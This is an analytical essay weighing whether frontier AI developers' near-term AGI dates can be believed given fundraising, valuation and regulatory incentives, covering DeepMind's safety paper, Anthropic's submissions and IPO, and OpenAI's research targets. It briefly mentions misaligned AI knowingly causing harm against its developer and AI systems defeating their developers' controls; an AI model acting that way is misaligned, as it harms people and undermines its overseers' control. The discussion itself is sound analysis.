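# Can frontier AI developers' near-term AGI dates be believed, given what the companies stand to gain?

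## What the safety documents say about when AGI could arrive

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that is at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. Several companies are trying to build it. The best known are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. People in the field call them frontier developers because they train the most capable general AI models.

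Since early 2025, all three companies have published documents that give dates between late 2026 and 2030 for AGI or something like it. Critics distrust these dates because the companies stand to gain if others believe them. Defenders reply that the developers see evidence nobody else can. The wording is often weaker than the headlines and varies a good deal between documents, so it helps to know what the companies wrote before weighing either view.

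The documents are of several kinds. A technical safety plan describes the research a company intends to do to prevent future systems from causing severe harm. A safety policy, such as Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, commits a company to test its models for dangerous capabilities and to add precautions when it finds them. Because the precautions depend on capabilities, such a policy can work without any date. Companies also write to governments to argue for particular policies, and they cite dates in those submissions as reasons for urgency. Chief executives publish essays under their own names. OpenAI has mostly published targets for its own research.

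### What the dates refer to

*Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind blog post, gives the short definition of AGI above and says that AGI "could be here within the coming years". The post introduced a much longer paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which uses a stricter standard. It plans for "Exceptional AGI", a system that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. An AI that did most office work as well as an ordinary employee could meet the blog post's definition and still fall well short of the paper's. A Google spokesperson told Fortune that "a strict definition is not central to our argument" (Nolan, 2025, *Google DeepMind 145-page paper predicts AGI will match human skills by 2030*).

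Anthropic prefers the term "powerful AI" and defines it more strictly. The system must match or exceed Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines, use a computer as a remote worker would, carry out tasks lasting days or weeks without supervision, and control laboratory or factory equipment through digital connections. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, also requires that the hardware used to train the model be able to run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and he summarizes the result as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

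OpenAI's founding charter defined AGI in terms of economically valuable work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) similarly defines it as systems that perform most such work at or above human level across a wide range of domains.

These differences in definition can move a date by decades. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2023, the combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047 that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. For the full automation of labor, which requires employers to put the machines to work, the 50% date was 2116, 69 years later. So a date for "powerful AI" can't be compared directly with a date for "AGI".

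### Google DeepMind's argument about 2030

Google DeepMind's 145-page paper, released on 2 April 2025, is mostly about preventing misuse and misalignment (roughly, an AI system knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent). In a short list of background assumptions, Shah and colleagues write that they are "highly uncertain" about timelines but "crucially" find it "plausible" that developers will build powerful AI systems by 2030.

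Section 3.1 of the paper gives the supporting argument, which defends a narrower claim than the one about 2030. The claim is that the current approach to building AI will remain dominant for the foreseeable future. The paper defines this approach as using large and growing amounts of computation and data, turning them into capability through learning and search, and developing algorithms that use them more efficiently. It considers two ways the claim could be false. Progress could stall, or a different approach could take over. The paper gives a three-step argument against the first possibility.

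The first step in the argument is that growth in compute (the computation that goes into an AI system), data and algorithmic efficiency drove past progress. Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated that the compute in the largest training runs grew about 4 times a year from 2010 to 2024. Other researchers had found "scaling laws", smooth curves along which a language model's prediction errors fall as its compute, data and size increase. A 2020 study followed this trend across six orders of magnitude. Fewer prediction errors aren't the same as more ability, so the paper also cites work showing that average scores on ability tests are fairly predictable from compute. A 2024 study estimated that better algorithms had halved the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months since 2012.

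The second step is that these inputs can plausibly keep growing at the same rates for five years. This isn't obvious, because growth of 4 times a year is faster than the peak spread of mobile phones (2 times a year) or of human genome sequencing (3.3 times). The main support for this step is a 2024 study in which Sevilla and colleagues asked whether a training run of 2e29 FLOP would be feasible in 2030. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and 2e29 is a 2 followed by 29 zeros, about 10,000 times the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-4. At 4 times a year, a 10,000-fold increase takes a little under seven years, roughly the gap between GPT-4's release in 2023 and 2030, so the 2e29 figure assumes that the existing trend continues.

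Sevilla and colleagues looked at four things that might stop such a run:

- electric power, where they expected data center campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts to be available;
- chips, where they projected capacity equivalent to 100 million of Nvidia's H100 processors;
- training data, which they thought would suffice if developers also used images, video and other non-text material;
- the "latency wall", a limit on speed that comes from the minimum time a network needs to process each batch of data.

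They concluded that none of the four would break the trend before 2030. The build-out would also cost hundreds of billions of dollars, but Shah and colleagues think developers might well pay, because wages and other labor compensation make up more than half of world GDP and the reward for automating work is therefore enormous. If the efficiency trend also held, the two trends together would multiply effective compute by about 185,000 in five years, with hardware and spending contributing a factor of about 1,000.

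The third step, that more inputs will continue to produce more capability, has the weakest evidence. The paper cites no new studies for it. It argues from the track record in the first step that it "would be surprising" if further scaling stopped delivering meaningful gains, but concedes that this "is certainly possible". Its own ratings of the evidence fall from "strongly supported" for the first claim to "solid evidence" for the second and "reasonable support" for the third.

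They give three reasons to doubt that a rival approach will take over: the current one has a large head start in money and trained people, its continued success would discourage investment in alternatives, and they know of no alternative that shows similar promise. They don't regard these reasons as decisive, since science has seen many such shifts.

These steps don't establish that AGI will arrive by 2030. "Meaningful increases" in capability by then could mean a system that matches the top one percent of skilled adults, or one far better than GPT-4 that still fails at much of what those adults do. The argument doesn't show how much compute it would take to match them. It does support the claims that the inputs could grow enormously by 2030 and that nobody has identified a barrier that would make AGI by then unreasonable to consider. That is roughly enough to call AGI by 2030 "plausible",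 but much too little to call it "likely".

Shah and colleagues chose the year partly for practical reasons. They say they looked five years ahead because they can make "reasonably informed estimates" of the inputs over that period, and because planning much further ahead is hard in a fast-moving field. A team using the same method in 2027 would presumably have written 2032. However, the key numbers come from published research, the most important of it by Epoch AI, so an outsider can check the argument without access to Google's internal information.

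### The sentence about the end of the decade

In section 3.3 of the paper, Shah and colleagues discuss timelines directly, mostly by reporting other people's forecasts. Ajeya Cotra's 2022 estimate for AI with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution had a median of 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030. Tom Davidson, reasoning only from broad reference classes rather than the details of how AI might develop, estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave an 80% chance that an AI would pass a demanding version of the Turing test by 2029. Shah and colleagues give no probability of their own, and they advise caution about "placing significant mass on any particular future trajectory".

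Some outlets reported a forecast anyway. AiNews' *Google DeepMind Predicts AGI by 2030, Details Safety Plans in 145-Page Report* attributes to the paper a statement that its authors "anticipate the development of an Exceptional AGI" before the end of the current decade. Most of those words appear in section 3.3, but in a definition of "short timelines," a phrase the paper uses "to refer to" the development of an Exceptional AGI before the decade ends. The defining sentence does not include "we anticipate" and makes no prediction.

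More careful writers also use headlines that claim more than their articles do. Nolan's headline says that the paper "predicts" AGI by 2030, while the article says AGI "could plausibly arrive". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, accurately summarized the assumption as "could happen by 2030" in his newsletter, but the title of that issue says that DeepMind sees AGI by 2030 (Clark, 2025, *Import AI 407*).

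Some of the people involved have firmer views than the paper expresses. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and one of the paper's authors, has for many years given 2028 as his median forecast for AGI, according to Nolan, meaning he thinks AGI is as likely as not to arrive by then. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said in March 2025 that AGI would probably come in five to ten years. The paper has thirty authors, and "plausible" may be the strongest word they could all accept.

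### Anthropic's dates

Anthropic's dates are earlier and its wording is less consistent. In a 6 March 2025 response to a White House request for advice on a national AI plan, Anthropic (2025) wrote that powerful AI systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", based on "current research trajectories". Read literally, this gives the early end of a range but no latest date. The introduction to the same document makes an unhedged prediction: "Powerful AI technology will be built during this Administration." The administration's term ends in January 2029.

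In the web announcement of the submission, Anthropic wrote "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". This changes the submission's "could" to "expect" and drops most of 2027 from the range. The announcement attributes the expectation to *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay that Amodei published in October 2024. Amodei later said the essay had also allowed that powerful AI might be "considerably further out". The submission and its announcement therefore contain an earliest date, a deadline and a central expectation, so a critic and a defender of Anthropic can both quote the company correctly and still disagree about what it predicted.

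Amodei's own essays are more careful. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January, Amodei (2026) again says that powerful AI "could be as little as 1–2 years away" but could also take considerably longer. Amodei sees "a decent chance" that it comes within one to two years and "a very strong chance" that it comes in the next few. Amodei argues mainly from the scaling trend, writing that if the exponential continues, "which is not certain", AI will be better than humans at essentially everything within a few years. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported the "decent chance" as Amodei's "strong belief that within a year or two" the world will face a country of geniuses in a datacenter.

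The essay also relies on evidence from inside the company, which the argument in DeepMind's section 3.1 does not. Amodei writes that AI already produces much of Anthropic's code and so speeds up work on the next models, and that this loop may be one to two years from one generation of AI building the next by itself. He also cites five years of watching progress "from within Anthropic" and how the next few months of models "are shaping up". Readers outside the company cannot check the claim about upcoming models.

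*Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay Amodei published in June 2026, says powerful AI is "likely" if the scaling laws hold for another year or two. Counted from publication, that means mid-2027 to mid-2028, whereas the White House submission had said late 2026 or 2027. It would be a bit unfair to call this simply a delay, because the earlier window was for what "could" happen and the later one is for what is "likely". But the start of the window did move back by about half a year in fifteen months.

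### OpenAI's research targets

OpenAI's most specific dates are for something narrower than AGI. By early 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that the company was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it", without saying when. In a livestream on 28 October 2025, Altman and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, announced the goals of building an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Altman said OpenAI would explain what it meant by an automated researcher "rather than satisfy everyone with a definition for AGI", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*. He also said the company "may totally fail at this goal", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. A writer at The Information nonetheless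 described the dates as a "very specific prediction".

In *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first of its two goals, the intern. By an intern it means a system that people can direct to do clearly specified pieces of research, some of which would take an experienced researcher several days. It reports "strong progress" toward the second goal, a system that advances deep learning and alignment research under human supervision. It also cautions that people still set the research priorities, and that overall progress probably won't keep pace with its measures of agent use and coding.

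OpenAI's target is an odd kind of evidence about timing because the company controls some of what decides whether it succeeds, including how it spends its compute and, to a degree, what counts as success. A system that does AI research well would also not necessarily match people at law or medicine, though many in the field expect those abilities to follow soon after.

The table sets the dated statements side by side, oldest first.

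| Document | Term used | Date given | Strength of claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, submission to the White House, March 2025 | Powerful AI | As soon as late 2026 or 2027 | "Could emerge" |
| Same submission, introduction | Powerful AI technology | Before January 2029 ("during this Administration") | "Will be built" |
| Anthropic, web announcement of the submission | Powerful AI | Late 2026 or early 2027 | "We expect" |
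| Shah and colleagues, technical safety plan, April 2025 | Powerful AI systems; Exceptional AGI | By 2030 | "Plausible", with timelines "highly uncertain" |
| Dragan and colleagues, blog post, April 2025 | AGI | "Within the coming years" | "Could be here" |
| Amodei, essay, January 2026 | Powerful AI | One to two years; the next few years | "Decent chance"; "very strong chance" |
| Amodei, essay, June 2026 | Powerful AI | After a year or two more of scaling | "Likely", if the scaling laws hold |
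| OpenAI, research report, September 2026 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | A target, with "strong progress" |

### Forecasts and planning premises

Some statements in the table are forecasts, which estimate how probable something is, and others are planning premises, which are possibilities that a plan should cover. A planner may well think such a possibility improbable, just as most homeowners insure against fire without expecting one.

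Suppose a safety measure costs 1 unit, would prevent a loss of 50 units if AGI arrived by 2030, and would otherwise be useless. With a 10% chance of AGI by 2030, the expected benefit is 5 units, five times the cost, so a sensible company would take the measure even if it thinks there is a 90% chance that AGI won't arrive by then. The break-even probability is the cost divided by the loss prevented, or 2%. An observer who sees the company take the measure can therefore infer little more than that the company puts the chance above 2%.

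Shah and colleagues use 2030 as a planning assumption. Because timelines "may be very short", they concentrate on safety methods that a developer could apply to its existing systems at any time. A probability like Cotra's 15% would be ample justification for planning this way. But the plan leaves out slower, more fundamental research, which they think is worth funding too. A later Google DeepMind report, *From AGI to ASI* (Leibo, Dafoe and colleagues, 2026), starts from an even larger assumption, that human-level AGI exists, and examines how AI might develop from there. That question can be usefully studied without a view on when AGI will arrive.

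How likely near-term AGI has to be depends on what the prediction is used to justify. In its submission, Anthropic asked the federal government to aim for 50 additional gigawatts of power for the AI industry by 2027. That would cost far more than a research program, and it would be hard to justify on a 2% or even a 10% chance that the capacity will be needed so soon.

Amodei's January essay falls in between. He calls near-term powerful AI a "premise" and reasons from it, but he also gives it "a very strong chance" of arriving within a few years, which is a forecast by any ordinary standard. The distinction affects what a missed date would show. If 2030 ends without AGI, that won't prove it was unreasonable in 2025 to call its arrival by then plausible. Anthropic's "we expect" is much easier to test, because its window closes in early 2027.

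## The charge that near dates serve fundraising, valuation and regulation

Critics of the AI companies think near dates benefit the people who announce them. The AI Now Institute, a New York research group that studies the power of technology companies, argues this in a chapter on what it regards as the mythology of AGI. It writes that firms building very large models "constantly assert that AGI is months or weeks away" and that this promise is central to how they sell themselves to investors. The chapter also describes a "market-preserving function" of the promise. Large models improve when developers add data and computation, which favors the few companies that already control both. As long as AGI seems close, investors have a reason to keep paying for more data and computation, and those companies keep their lead.

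The phrase "months or weeks" overstates how near the companies' published dates are. AI Now cites two sources for it: a January 2025 blog post by Altman, which gave no date for AGI, and a 2023 paper in which Microsoft researchers reported "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4. Even the unusually early dates in Anthropic's March 2025 submission were about a year and a half away.

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that AGI promises last because they are "deep hype", which promises to transform civilization at some undefined point in the future. Nobody can check such a promise now, so the attention and investment continue. Ordinary hype, by contrast, gathers around a product or a breakthrough and often ends in disappointment. The paper also argues that promoters present AGI as both imminent and distant. They can use the near date to justify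 fast investment and light regulation, and the distant one to avoid answering for a missed prediction.

This fits Altman's 2024 remark that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away much better than it fits Anthropic's "late 2026 or early 2027", which anyone will soon be able to check. It's also hard to see what would count against the theory, because if near dates and vague or distant ones are all signs of deep hype, the dates can't confirm or refute it.

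Several well-known critics mostly attack the idea of AGI and treat incentives as secondary. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, told the US Senate in May 2023 that "we're not that close" to AGI despite the media hype, at the hearing where Altman warned about its dangers. AI Now cites the linguist Emily Bender and the political scientist Henry Farrell among scholars who deny that large models could be intelligent in the way people are. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres have traced the pursuit of AGI to a family of utopian ideologies, and Belsunces Gonçalves draws on their work to describe OpenAI's early backers. In the 2025 essay *AGI Is Not a Milestone*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that no single capability threshold would bring sudden economic effects, which would make any date for AGI less informative than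 it sounds.

If these critics are right, the dates are wrong or ill-defined whatever the companies' motives. A financial motive could explain why a company would give a near date without good evidence, but it can't show that AGI is far away.

### Lying, self-deception, recruitment and publicity

Critics often run together four accusations that need different evidence.

The harshest version of the charge is that developers lie, announcing dates they don't privately believe. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, comes close to saying this in *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025). He says that businesses have "made these big investments, and they have to pay off", and portrays their warnings as a way of making the public dependent on them. A private forecast that contradicted a public one would prove lying, such as an internal plan that assumes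 AGI in 2045 at a company telling investors 2028. Kersting, AI Now and Belsunces Gonçalves offer no evidence of that kind.

Self-deception is a milder and probably more plausible accusation. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026), who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, says of Amodei, "I believe *he believes* the things he is saying", though he won't say the same of Altman or Elon Musk. He thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", and that money distorts good intentions in predictable ways. Karpf is writing about Amodei's policy proposals, but the same pressure could distort a forecast. The sign would be a predicted date that changed whenever the company's needs changed.

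A company can also end up with near dates because of whom it hires. Sean O hEigeartaigh, who directs a Cambridge University program on the future of AI, told Barfield that people who are very optimistic about present techniques are "probably more likely to go and work at one of the companies" pursuing them. Shane Legg's record seems to fit this explanation better than either of the first two accusations. According to Belsunces Gonçalves, Legg was already giving a 50% chance of AGI by 2028 in 2011, a year after he co-founded DeepMind and three years before Google bought it. Because his forecast stayed the same for well over a decade, through the takeover and several changes of fashion in AI, it is hard to explain by what the company needed in any particular year, but it does suggest that people with short timelines start AGI companies.

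The last accusation concerns publicity. People at a large company hold many different views, and the company decides which views to put in an announcement. Anthropic wrote "could emerge" in its submission but "we expect" on its web page. Nobody had to lie or fool themselves to make that change, because some people at the company presumably did expect it. But the company seemed more confident to readers who saw only the web page than to readers of the submission.

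If a date is a lie, readers learn nothing from it about what the speaker believes. In the other three cases somebody does believe the date, but that person may be biased or unrepresentative.

### Fundraising

Barfield notes that predictions of near AGI help justify the hundreds of billions of dollars going into computing hardware and energy. Belsunces Gonçalves cites as an example OpenAI's April 2025 funding round of up to $40 billion, which valued the company at $300 billion. According to the paper, the round's explicit objective was to fuel AGI research, although researchers still disagreed about what AGI was and whether current methods could produce it.

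Venture capital makes such a promise unusually effective. A venture fund expects most of its investments to fail and relies on a few big successes, so a small chance of a world-changing product can be worth more than a good chance of a modest one. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that investors therefore encourage founders to overpromise. A fund must also repay its own backers in about ten years, so a founder who predicts AGI "perhaps in 2045" will find it harder to raise money, even if that date is more accurate.

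At least one pitch did use a date in this way. TechCrunch reported in April 2023 on a fundraising deck in which Anthropic told investors that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. The claim is about competitive position and doesn't mention AGI by name, but it gives investors a deadline, as the critics describe.

Later figures for investors concern sales. In August 2026, as Anthropic sought investors for its share offering, it was aiming for up to $200 billion in annual revenue by 2028, according to Semafor's *Amodei addresses AI backlash* (2026). Its second-quarter revenue had been more than $11.5 billion, 14 times higher than before, or about $46 billion a year at that rate. Reaching $200 billion would require sales to grow a little more than fourfold. Given the recent growth, an investor could find that believable without having an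 opinion about AGI.

Belsunces Gonçalves makes the bolder claim that shifting timelines "often reflect funding cycles". To support it, the paper would need to compare the dates of forecasts with those of funding rounds and show whether the predicted arrival of AGI moved closer before each round. It lists five statements by Legg, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis but no funding dates.

A forecast made close to a funding round is weak evidence that fundraising influenced it, unless the company's forecasts also change in the direction that theory predicts. These companies raise capital so often that almost any statement falls within a few months of a round. Anthropic, for example, announced a $3.5 billion round on 3 March 2025 and sent its dates to the White House three days later. That timing could seem suspicious, or it could seem innocent because the money had already arrived.

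Comparing the companies gives the critics slightly more support. Google can fund DeepMind's research from its other businesses, and DeepMind's paper gives the latest and most cautious date of the three. Anthropic has depended on outside capital and gave the earliest date. We would expect this pattern if needing money led companies to give earlier dates, but also if people who expected AGI soon left established companies to start new ones. There are also only three companies to compare.

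By the autumn of 2026 Anthropic no longer needed investors to survive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates from the company's prospectus that it had raised $141 billion, still had $131 billion of it, and took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of the year. But it had also committed to roughly $800 billion of computing, which is about six times its cash, or twelve years of revenue at its third-quarter rate of $16.8 billion a quarter. A company with those commitments still needs its customers and lenders to believe in very large growth.

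Critics have also used financial motives to explain calls for slower AI development. When Amodei and others made such a call in September 2026, Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggested that the real reason could be how fast Anthropic and OpenAI were spending money. Mowshowitz's figures make this explanation less persuasive for Anthropic. If a need for cash explains both the talk of imminent AGI and the calls to slow down, it doesn't help much in predicting what a company will say.

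### Valuation and Anthropic's share sale

The prospect of near-term AGI can add a great deal to a company's value even if investors think it improbable. In an invented example, a company is worth $0.5 trillion today if AI turns out to be an ordinary software business, and $10 trillion if the company builds powerful AI. If investors put the chance of the second outcome at 10%, the company is worth 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 10 = $1.45 trillion. At 20% it is worth $2.4 trillion. An executive who raises investors' estimate from 10% to 20% therefore adds $950 billion to the company's value, even though investors still think powerful AI is unlikely.

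Developers have a financial incentive to persuade investors that AGI will come sooner, apart from any incentive to persuade them that it will come at all. For an investor who discounts future money at 10% a year, a $10 trillion payoff is worth about $3.9 trillion today if it comes in ten years and about $6.2 trillion if it comes in five.

Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, so the sums at stake are no longer hypothetical. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft prospectus to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and it filed the public version on 26 October (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic files SEC paperwork as AI giant prepares for major IPO*). Trading began on the Nasdaq on 19 November. According to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), the company sold shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, more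 than any earlier initial public offering. SpaceX had set the previous record of $75 billion in June.

Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) put the company's value at $1.5 trillion as trading began. Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that the share price peaked at $114.99 that day, briefly valuing Anthropic at more than $2 trillion, and closed at just over $97.

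The investment bank Needham set a target of $150 a share, nearly double the offer price, according to Dina (2026), in *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite': Anthropic IPO*. Some investors feared an AI bubble. Dina also reports that staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day, so the incentive extends beyond the executives. A researcher who helps to write a safety document may own stock whose price depends on how capable readers think the company's future models will be.

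Karpf complains that Anthropic was "boasting about" a total addressable market of $30 trillion while its chief executive called for restraint. Total addressable market is all the revenue a company could earn if it won every possible customer, and companies selling shares like to make it large. Anthropic's figure is close to the annual output of the US economy. It makes little sense unless AI can do a large share of the world's paid work, so it relies on something like AGI. But it has no date, and investors seem to have treated it skeptically, since a valuation of $1.5 trillion is 5% of one year of that supposed revenue.

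The prospectus is the best place to look for a commercial use of AGI, because its purpose is to sell shares. It is also a legal disclosure that must list what might go wrong, and buyers can sue over misleading statements, so lawyers strongly influence the wording. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, counts 94 pages of risks. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Unveils IPO Filing Showing Soaring Sales And AI Risks* (2026) reports that they range from the company's conflict with the Trump administration to AI systems acting on their own.

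The founders' letter at the front of the prospectus calls AI "one of the most consequential technologies in human history", as quoted in TechSpot's *Anthropic files to go public* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic prepares for potential $2 trillion IPO valuation* put the company's warning of "catastrophic existential risks to humanity" in its headline. But Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, found that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, that it treats the problem of controlling AI as fairly ordinary, and that Anthropic tries to "sound as much as possible like a normal company". He takes the risk of human extinction very seriously, which may make him quick to notice when it gets little attention. Still, if frightening readers helped to sell shares, the prospectus would probably do more of it.

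He found the filing much less restrained about capabilities. By his reading, Anthropic's core business plan is to "close the loop", meaning to have AI systems improve AI systems, and the filing says that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails. Amodei had written in January that one generation of AI might build the next by itself within one to two years. Buyers of the shares were therefore paying partly for something very close to what the dated forecasts describe.

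Anthropic's prospectus supports part of the charge. The company does pitch investors on a future in which AI improves itself, and that future is worth more to them the sooner it arrives. The prospectus gives less support to the idea that talk of danger is part of the pitch.

### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

Critics also cite OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its largest early backer. AI Now writes that the agreement defined AGI as AI that can create $100 billion in profits, a figure that comes from press reports in December 2024. AI Now says the definition shows a "straightforwardly commercial logic" underneath the talk of transforming science.

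The definition mattered because of a long-standing clause in the partnership. Microsoft's license covered only the technology that OpenAI built before reaching AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when it had reached it. OpenAI thus had a financial reason to declare AGI early, which would free its later models from Microsoft's claims, and Microsoft had a reason to want a demanding definition. A $100 billion threshold helped Microsoft by putting AGI further off, since a very capable but unprofitable system wouldn't qualify.

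In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft changed the terms of their agreement. An independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models would run until 2032 and include models built after AGI. Both changes reduced what OpenAI could gain from declaring AGI.

The clause is good evidence that AGI had commercial consequences in at least one contract, but weaker evidence about forecasts. Microsoft's rights depended on whether AGI had arrived, and a prediction by Altman that it would arrive in 2028 changed nobody's rights or payments. The prediction might have strengthened OpenAI's bargaining position when it renegotiated with Microsoft, but that is speculation.

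### Three accounts of what the companies want from government

Critics give three accounts of how near dates influence regulation, and they don't fit together very well.

The first is that alarm leads to rules that favor established companies. *Anthropic Armageddon*, a July 2026 opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, says in its headline that Amodei's "doomsday fears conveniently crush his competition". As in other industries, the same compliance cost can be a much heavier burden for a small company. If every developer had to pay for a $20 million audit, to use an invented figure, the cost would be about 0.03% of Anthropic's annual revenue but might be all the money a small start-up has. Kersting's remark about becoming dependent on the companies also fits this argument.

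On the second account, talk of AGI draws attention away from harms that AI is already causing. AI Now says this talk gives governments "an excuse to sit on their hands" while existing systems affect their citizens. AI Now also argues that it places technical experts above people with firsthand knowledge, such as nurses deciding how a hospital should use AI or parents opposing facial recognition in schools. Belsunces Gonçalves borrows the term "wishful worries" for imagined threats that overshadow current ones, such as algorithmic bias, environmental damage and job displacement.

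The third account is about a race with China. If AGI is close and the first country to build it will dominate, it seems dangerous to regulate AI companies and patriotic to subsidize them. AI Now says the Biden and Trump administrations both supported American AI companies with investment, executive authority and regulatory inaction for this reason. It finds a precedent in the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, when the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on advanced AI, partly from fear of Japan. The program didn't produce the promised results, although in that case the government had made the promises, not companies.

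A company can't want both strict rules to keep out rivals and no rules so that it can beat China, at least not for the same activity. The second account is compatible with either aim. A company's requests to the government are therefore better evidence than the general observation that near dates might be useful to it.

### What the companies asked for and opposed

Anthropic has repeatedly asked for regulation. In June 2025 Amodei opposed a Republican plan to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, calling it "far too blunt an instrument", as The Hill's *Anthropic CEO* reported. A year later the company asked the federal government not to block state rules until national standards existed, according to The American Bazaar's *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (2026). It had also urged Congress and the states to modernize the technology used to pay unemployment benefits,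 in case AI causes layoffs. That request fits poorly with the claim that talk of AGI distracts from ordinary harms, though one request doesn't prove much.

In August 2026 Amodei endorsed a central regulator modeled on FINRA, the industry-funded, government-supervised body that oversees American stockbrokers. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, reported that David Sacks, the investor who became President Trump's AI adviser in 2025, mocked this as a "DMV for AI", after the offices that issue driving licenses. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a letter in which Amodei again asked the government to apply his proposals to every frontier company, and says they have had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. If the near dates were meant to obtain these rules, they haven't worked so far.

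One episode is evidence to the contrary. In October 2026 the Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal wrote to the Trump administration about a draft order from May that would have required a 60-day government evaluation of frontier models, followed by a 75-day trial with a limited set of users. The government could have blocked a model that posed unacceptable risks. *共和党斥AI危险论*, an article by 李 on a Chinese financial news site, summarizes the letter. Citing press reports, the senators say that the administration made the scheme voluntary and narrower after executives from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI objected. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Musk then reportedly complained to the president, and the testing window shrank from 90 days to 30 before the order appeared in June.

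Anthropic reportedly helped to weaken a mandatory federal review in about the same weeks that it was asking for federal standards. The senators were relying on journalists' accounts, and Anthropic may have objected to the draft because it wanted a different binding rule. But the episode fits Karpf's prediction that Anthropic's proposals are "subject to revision if-and-when they get in Anthropic's way".

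In its March 2025 submission, Anthropic asked for 50 gigawatts of new power. OpenAI, responding to the same consultation, asked for relief from state AI laws and warned about Chinese competition, which closely matches the third account. Both companies believed AGI was near but drew opposite conclusions about state regulation, so predicting a near date doesn't seem to commit a company to any particular policy. Anthropic asked for both rules for frontier developers and government help in building data centers, which combines the first and third accounts.

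### Karpf's objection to self-regulation

The most detailed version of the regulatory charge is Karpf's response to *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the September 2026 essay in which Amodei called for slower AI development. Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside every frontier company, that AI companies in democratic countries agree on common rules, and that the US and China coordinate on developing AI models. Karpf says these "are all potentially good ideas", but that each benefits Anthropic. The company already tests and audits its models the way it wants the government to require, so its rivals would bear most of the cost of changing.

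This is more convincing than the claim that Amodei wants to crush small competitors. The proposals cover frontier companies, and OpenAI and Google can easily afford audits. Karpf also notes that Altman and Musk responded favorably to the essay. That could mean that the plan doesn't disadvantage them much, or that the largest companies share an interest in supervising themselves.

Karpf mainly criticizes the evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors have influence only because the government requires them and can impose ruinous fines. He also asks who would pay the AI evaluators, given that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 and its competitors offer top engineers tens or hundreds of millions. If the industry matches those salaries, the evaluators will depend on the companies they judge;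 if it doesn't, they will eventually apply for jobs there. Karpf thinks they would probably end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before its collapse. He would prefer existing authorities such as the Federal Trade Commission to hold the companies liable for the harm they cause.

Karpf may well be right about this, but we would still learn very little from it about when AGI will arrive. Someone who fully believes Amodei's dates has more reason to want a regulator that Anthropic doesn't control. Karpf does show that an executive can be sincere about a danger and still recommend remedies that suit the company, and something similar could happen with forecasts.

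### Whether warnings work as marketing

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark addressed a related suspicion, that AI companies' safety warnings are marketing, in April 2025, when Google DeepMind published a safety paper. He asked readers to imagine Ford announcing a research program on the "car as an adversary" and admitting that it couldn't rule out its cars deciding to run over crowds of people. A customer who threatened to buy from Chrysler instead would learn that its cars had the same problem. Clark was perplexed that such statements from AI companies didn't draw more attention, and that some people took them for "a form of galaxy brained marketing", meaning a sales trick too clever to make sense.

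The comparison works for most products, but Clark leaves out one way in which AI differs. Nobody wants a car more because it might attack pedestrians. But an AI system clever enough to defeat its developer's controls would also be clever enough to do extremely valuable work, so a warning about the danger also implies the value. This is why Kersting and AI Now can treat the warnings and the promises as a single message. Clark also has a large stake in the answer, and his reply covers only warnings of harm, which leaves open that a date can serve as advertising.

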